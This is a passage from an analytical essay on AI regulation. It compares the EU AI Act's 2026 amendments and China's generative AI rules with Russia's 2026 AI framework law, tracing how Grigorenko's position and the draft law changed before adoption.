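The biggest change delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and for those built into products by 12. Lawmakers also lightened some duties. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Small and medium-sized firms may file simpler documentation. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery moves from the Act's own high-risk duties to equivalent requirements that the Commission must write into machinery law.

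Other changes made the Act stricter. Lawmakers added the ban on AI-made sexual images and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, more systems to supervise. The first eight bans, the chapter on general-purpose models and most of the high-risk requirements stayed. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also considers the changes limited, calling them "more cosmetic than real", but this disappoints her because she thinks the Act overregulates.

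Grigorenko is right about the political direction. In the Council's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cyprus's deputy minister Marilena Raouna presented the amendments as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". But "deregulation" describes the reduced paperwork better than the whole package, and Vesti's word, repeal, doesn't fit any part of it.

The reasons for the delay support his argument more than the delay itself does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late technical standards and late national authorities. In May 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies for standards that would tell developers how to meet the high-risk duties. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and published the first standard in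 October 2026. The EU had set dates for the duties before anyone could explain in detail how to fulfil them. This was a real case of legislating too early, but it supports a narrower argument than his, because the mistake was in the timetable and lawmakers could correct it without giving up the law.

The new ban is relevant to his other premise, that rules soon go out of date. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, spread after the Act's adoption, and the EU amended the Act to cover them within two years. Victims lacked this protection in the meantime, but they would also have lacked it without any statute.

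### China's open models and its binding rules

Grigorenko told Vesti that China's approach was based on "open models", which companies publish and any developer can use to build services. This is accurate about firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. However, it describes how companies release their products, while his account of Europe was about law, so the two are not directly comparable.

China also regulated generative AI before Europe did. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models. Companies that offer such services to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If a service can influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, China has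 also required labels on AI-generated content. Russia's drafters dropped a similar provision from their law.

Chinese developers still advanced after the Interim Measures took effect, and DeepSeek released its R1 model openly 17 months later, in January 2025. This counts against any general claim that early binding rules stop development. But the Chinese measures deal largely with content and exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, so China's progress doesn't show that the EU's rules would have been harmless there. China also built its rules one technology at a time instead of starting with a comprehensive AI law. Grigorenko could have cited that in his favour, as an argument for targeted regulation, but then he would have had to defend regulating early.

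### The call for common rules

On 8 October 2026, two weeks after the interview, Grigorenko spoke at the Global Digital Forum in Moscow, in a session on whether the AI race needs common rules. He said that rules apply within a state's territory, but AI is "a technology without borders", so the world needs an international approach to regulating it. RIA Novosti took these words from the forum's press service. CNews paraphrases him as adding that national laws on AI may contradict one another, and that common rules should not create barriers to its development.

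Part of this is persuasive. Anyone can download an open model and run it in another country, and a fraudster abroad is beyond the reach of Russian courts. A company that sells in 20 countries may face 20 incompatible sets of duties. But national law reaches further than he suggested. The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, because the EU can require companies to comply before they enter its market. Russia can do the same to foreign services that want Russian customers.

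His call for international rules is hard to reconcile with some of his reasons for waiting at home. If a national rule may be out of date by the time a government adopts it, a treaty among dozens of governments will take even longer to agree and amend. If it is unclear what to regulate, agreeing on that with other countries will be no easier. The timing is less of a problem, since he now thinks AI is used widely enough to make rules necessary. The two positions can also be reconciled by an argument he did not spell out. A country that regulates alone handicaps its own developers, while common rules also bind their competitors. On that argument, a government should delay regulation at home while seeking international agreement.

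It would then need something to propose, but the published accounts of Grigorenko's speech include no specific rule. Rossiyskaya Gazeta paraphrased him as saying that countries should find a "starting point", build shared expertise and recognise the resulting rules, and that AI should not threaten people and should fit the cultural values of different peoples. That last condition makes common rules harder to agree on, because governments disagree about what their values require of a chatbot. He also proposed no new body, but hoped the forum itself would become one of the places where countries decide what form regulation should take.

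He also said, correctly, that movement towards an international approach had already begun. Neznamov and colleagues list UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and the Council of Europe's AI convention of May 2024, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and in August the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. In the published accounts of his speech, Grigorenko neither backed any of these efforts nor explained what they lack.

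## From postponement to the framework law of 2026

In February 2026, less than a year after Grigorenko called it too early to regulate AI, his office set out a plan for a soft framework law aimed at high-risk uses. Businesses would have no general duties outside critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids and payment networks whose failure would do wide damage.

On 18 March the digital ministry, which Grigorenko oversees, published a draft that went much further and imposed duties on everyone from AI model developers to users. Ilya Pashchenko, a lawyer at Kuban State University, notes in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) that no federal executive body had officially published an AI bill before.

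Business objected, and the government revised the text in May and again in June. The cabinet approved it on 22 June and sent it to the Duma three days later, according to Vesti. CNews reported that deputies passed it in all three readings within two days, finishing on 8 July. Elena Butaeva, a law lecturer at the Baltic Federal University, wrote in Rossiyskaya Gazeta on 28 July that they had probably hurried because the industry asked them to. The Federation Council, the upper house, approved the law on 17 July, and Vesti reported on 26 July that President Putin had signed it. Its first provisions took effect on 1 September 2026.

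### Why the moment had come

Grigorenko announced the change of position on 8 April 2026, three weeks after the ministry published its draft. TASS, the state news agency, quoted him as saying that the state's goal was to introduce rules when they were needed and that "now is that moment for certain rules". He also said, citing estimates by large companies, that more than 20 million people in Russia used AI services.

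The same report paraphrases him as saying that any technology emerges outside established rules. This premise of his argument for waiting was reported five months before his fuller explanation in September, but more than a year after the decision to wait.

Twenty million is roughly one Russian in seven, far below the majority he claimed in September, so the two figures can hardly measure the same thing. His office had been describing the law since February, before he gave either number. He therefore seems to have cited mass use to justify a decision already made, rather than waiting for AI use to reach a certain level before deciding.

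On 7 July, while the bill was before the Duma, he gave Vesti two further reasons. One was to support Russian developers in the race between states, and the other was that legal definitions would let the government draw up long-term rules, strategies and roadmaps.

A fourth reason was the deputies' fragmented bills, which the government had already resisted in spring 2025. This is a sensible reason for a framework law, but it is also an argument against having waited so long, because the deputies had been filling a gap the government had left.

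### The March draft and the final law

The law firm BGP Litigation describes the first version in *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). The fullest accounts of the final text are Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) and Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Provision | Draft of 18 March 2026 | Federal Law No. 243-FZ |
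|---|---|---|
| Title | On the Fundamentals of State Regulation of the Fields of Application of AI Technologies | On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies |
| Scope | AI in general: developers, operators, service owners, users and state bodies | Large foundation models with at least one billion parameters |
| Model categories | Sovereign and national, with identical requirements; trusted | Sovereign and national, with different requirements |
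| Testing duties | Developers model the risks; operators test for unlawful uses | No general duty; developers of sovereign and national models take security measures and keep technical documentation |
| Localisation | All work on sovereign and national models in Russia, by Russian citizens and companies | Sovereign and national models answer requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia |
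| Training data | Russians compile the data for sovereign and national models in Russia; a copyright exception for data mining in general | No such rule on who compiles the data; a copyright exception only for training sovereign and national models |
| Labelling | Compulsory for AI-made audio and video | Optional for users, but services and large platforms must make it possible |
| Liability | Each party answers for defects it could have found with reasonable care | A general clause, with no specific penalties yet |
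| Start | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026, with most duties from 1 March 2027 |

The draft had much in common with a comprehensive AI law. Operators would have had to log incidents, appoint people responsible for safety, and suspend a system that threatened life or health. Officials could have carried out unscheduled inspections and issued binding orders. Social networks with 100,000 daily users would have had to look for unlabelled AI content themselves, then remove it or warn their users. BGP Litigation nevertheless called the draft "soft" regulation because it left many details to other bodies, so the term does not rule out binding obligations.

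The final law covers a much smaller part of the field. To count as a large foundation model, a model must pass the size threshold, suit many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. As Denuo points out, this excludes recommendation systems, computer vision and other specialised tools. The law would therefore probably not cover a narrow voice-cloning program, though it would cover a general chatbot model.

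In February, Grigorenko's office had described a law aimed at high-risk uses, but the statute classifies models by size and country of origin. It therefore covers a large model that writes birthday greetings but not a small one that helps diagnose cancer, though medical-device rules may still apply to the small one.

People affected by AI decisions lost the most in the revision. The March draft would have let them demand an explanation and a human review of an autonomous decision affecting their rights. It would also have let them appeal before going to court and, in cases the government chose, get service without AI. Pepeliaev Group, sl.legal and Denuo mention no such rights in the final law, and Butaeva, who counts eight articles removed, writes that it no longer deals with users at all. When Grigorenko called in September for citizens to be able to appeal, his government had already removed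 these provisions.

### What critics got removed

Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported on 8 July that market participants feared the limits on cross-border AI would lead to a complete ban on foreign models. Grigorenko had already said that Russia would not ban people from using foreign AI, according to Vesti on 8 June. The government then deleted the limits.

By 21 May, a revised draft had already dropped the restrictions on training data and let developers use any available datasets, according to *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The June version made labelling optional and left copyright and liability to later acts, although a copyright exception was restored before the Duma voted.

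Grigorenko's office said that it had reworked the copyright provisions after discussions with business. In a statement carried by Rossiyskaya Gazeta, it said that authors could keep their work out of training data by "technical means", such as meta-tags on web pages. Unless an author does so, the developer of a sovereign or national model may train on the work if it is lawfully obtained or openly available. The law doesn't mention payment, and Denuo assumes that the use will be free.

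Legal experts as well as companies objected to the original draft. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation found that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The drafters then stopped trying to decide who owns works made with AI. Providers of large models must now tell users who owns the output, which leaves the question to contracts and existing law.

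### Sovereign and national models

A developer seeking either status must be a Russian company in which the state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, control more than half of the votes. A foreign partner can therefore hold a minority stake. The developer must also use Russian-owned data centres in Russia to store user data and answer requests.

The Russian developer of a sovereign model must do all of the work and be able to repeat it from the beginning, including the training. A national model may include foreign components under an open licence, even a complete foreign model. A Russian company could start from the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek, as long as it controls the essential characteristics of the result. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported on 19 July that Roman Kuznetsov of the digital ministry had named Yandex's YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat as examples of the two categories.

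Accounts of the law differ on how it applies "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", an official phrase that covers patriotism and strong families, among other things. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, parliament's own newspaper, wrote on 26 July that the law obliges developers to confirm that their AI conforms to these values. But Pepeliaev Group and sl.legal list confirmation as a condition of sovereign or national status. The lawyers' reading is more convincing because it matches the law's definitions of the two categories, as quoted by LINUX.ORG.RU, a Russian technology forum. Respect for these values is among the law's general aims, but only developers seeking either status have to pass the check.

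Refusing the check could still mean going without the state support, access to government data for training, and copyright exception that status brings. Holders may also help draft ethical rules for AI and prepare policy proposals, according to ПРАЙМ's *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* (2026). Yandex and Sber already had that kind of influence through the AI Alliance, and the law now gives it a statutory basis.

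The most valuable benefit may be a protected market. The government can list the fields in which organisations may use only sovereign or national models, so any developer who wants customers there would in practice have to pass the values check. In *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the law firm Firm.One warns that state support and reserved fields could lead the competition authority to treat these developers as dominant companies, which might then have to justify refusing rivals access to data.

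### "No restrictions, no prohibitions"

Grigorenko told Vesti on 7 July that the bill "contains no restrictions, no prohibitions". There is a good case that it contains no prohibitions. None of the four law firms lists a banned practice like those in the EU's AI Act. The drafters had removed the cross-border limits, and the law rules out restrictions on international cooperation in AI, as ПРАЙМ reports. People who make a video with a large model don't have to label it.

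The framework law imposes light but binding duties, some of them on businesses outside critical infrastructure, which were to be left alone under the February plan. From 1 March 2027, anyone who provides a large foundation model must make labelling possible and tell users about rights to the output. Websites on which users create personal pages and share content must also offer labelling if they carry advertising and have more than 500,000 Russian users a day. Developers of sovereign and national models must secure them, set rules for their operation and keep technical documentation.

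The government's power to reserve fields for domestic models matters more. If it reserved hospitals, for example, they could not adopt foreign models, which is a prohibition even if the government calls it something else. Parliament has only moved the decision from the statute to a government decree. A transitional rule lets an organisation keep using another model in a reserved field until 1 September 2032, but only if it already uses the model there on 1 March 2027 and the data stay in Russia.

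On 8 July Grigorenko said in a statement carried by Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the law was needed partly to protect citizens from deepfakes. Its main tool is the optional label, which a fraudster imitating someone's daughter will not use. He added that the government was already working on measures against such fraud, so he apparently did not think the law was enough.

### Pashchenko's criticism

Pashchenko published his analysis on 30 March 2026, while the first draft was open for comment. He welcomed the public discussion but found the text legally uncertain. The draft announced a risk-based approach but left to subordinate acts the criteria for judging risk, the safety requirements and the procedures for assessing compliance. He also thought the terms "sovereign", "national" and "trusted" lacked clear legal meaning. In his view, this would make it harder to predict how officials and courts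 would apply the law.

The final law addresses some of his criticisms of the terms. It separates sovereign from national models, which the draft had treated identically, and drops trusted models. It mostly does not address his criticism that important questions were delegated. The government still has to decide how a developer obtains status, how a model's values are checked, which characteristics of a national model count as essential, and where other models are excluded. The drafters also did not add the missing risk criteria to the statute, but removed most of the duties that would have depended on them.

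The law also allows federal statutes and presidential acts to set special rules for defence, policing, road safety, diplomacy and "public administration", according to the Moskva news agency. "Public administration" could cover almost anything a ministry does with AI, including uses where citizens most need to know the rules in advance.

This design can reasonably be defended on grounds of speed. Volodin, the Duma's speaker, said that the details would come through subordinate acts so as not to lose time, in remarks from Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted by LINUX.ORG.RU. A government can amend a decree much faster than parliament can amend a statute, which matters if rules go out of date as quickly as Grigorenko says. Pashchenko himself accepts that law will always lag behind AI, and gives the example of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which came into mass use only in 2025.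 But a decree that can change quickly is also harder for companies to plan around. The values check is poorly suited to delegation in any case, because the values it covers, such as patriotism, do not change with each new AI model.

### Does the law carry out the argument or abandon it?

The law's timing, which is part of the case that Grigorenko changed his mind, is weak evidence. Putin signed the law 17 months after the February 2025 statement, sooner than the two-year wait the press had reported, but the two-year figure has no named source. The law's start date also fits a two-year wait, because most of the duties begin on 1 March 2027, two years and two days after www1.ru reported his statement. This is probably a coincidence, but developers will have had roughly the whole two years without new duties under this law.

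The March draft is better evidence of a change. Thirteen months after Grigorenko called regulation premature, a ministry he supervised proposed testing duties, inspections and a chain of liability for AI in general. The government would not have published that text if it still believed that nobody knew what to regulate.

The final law fits his argument much better. It is narrow, mainly supports developers, and leaves fast-changing details to acts that the government can revise. Much of that fit came about because the government cut back the draft after businesses and the Codification Council objected. The power to reserve fields for domestic models comes from the wish to support Russian developers, not from the argument for waiting, and it could slow the adoption of AI if a foreign model were better.

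The law therefore follows Grigorenko's argument more than it departs from it, but largely by postponing regulation of AI's development and use. It sets out which developers the state will favour but contains little on who pays when a system injures someone or what a bank must do before software refuses a loan, which the government is still waiting to settle.

### After 1 September

Grigorenko said in September 2026 that the government planned no second package of AI legislation. In July he had described the law as a frame "from which further regulation is possible". The two statements are compatible if the further regulation is to come through subordinate acts. Parliament may still want further legislation, since Volodin said in the State Duma's notice of 8 July that deputies must return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year. Firm.One wrote on 17 July that work on further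 federal AI laws was continuing, but the example it cited was the March draft itself, so this is weak evidence of a new bill.

The same firm describes a more concrete proposal, draft amendments to the law on strategic investments that would count developing, deploying or selling AI technology as a strategic activity. Foreign investors might then need official approval to buy into companies that merely use AI in their products. Companies would face this restriction even though Grigorenko's AI law did not contain it.

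Mikhail Shvydkoi, the president's special envoy for international cultural cooperation, also urged Russia in September not to relax on regulating AI. He does not run digital policy, so his call did not commit the government, but it showed that not everyone in official circles was satisfied with the new law.

On 3 August, sl.legal reported that the government had published a draft resolution making the digital ministry the main AI regulator. The ministry would write many of the subordinate acts, but their requirements are not yet settled. The provisions on sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027, but developers cannot obtain either status until the government sets procedures for granting it and for checking a model's values.
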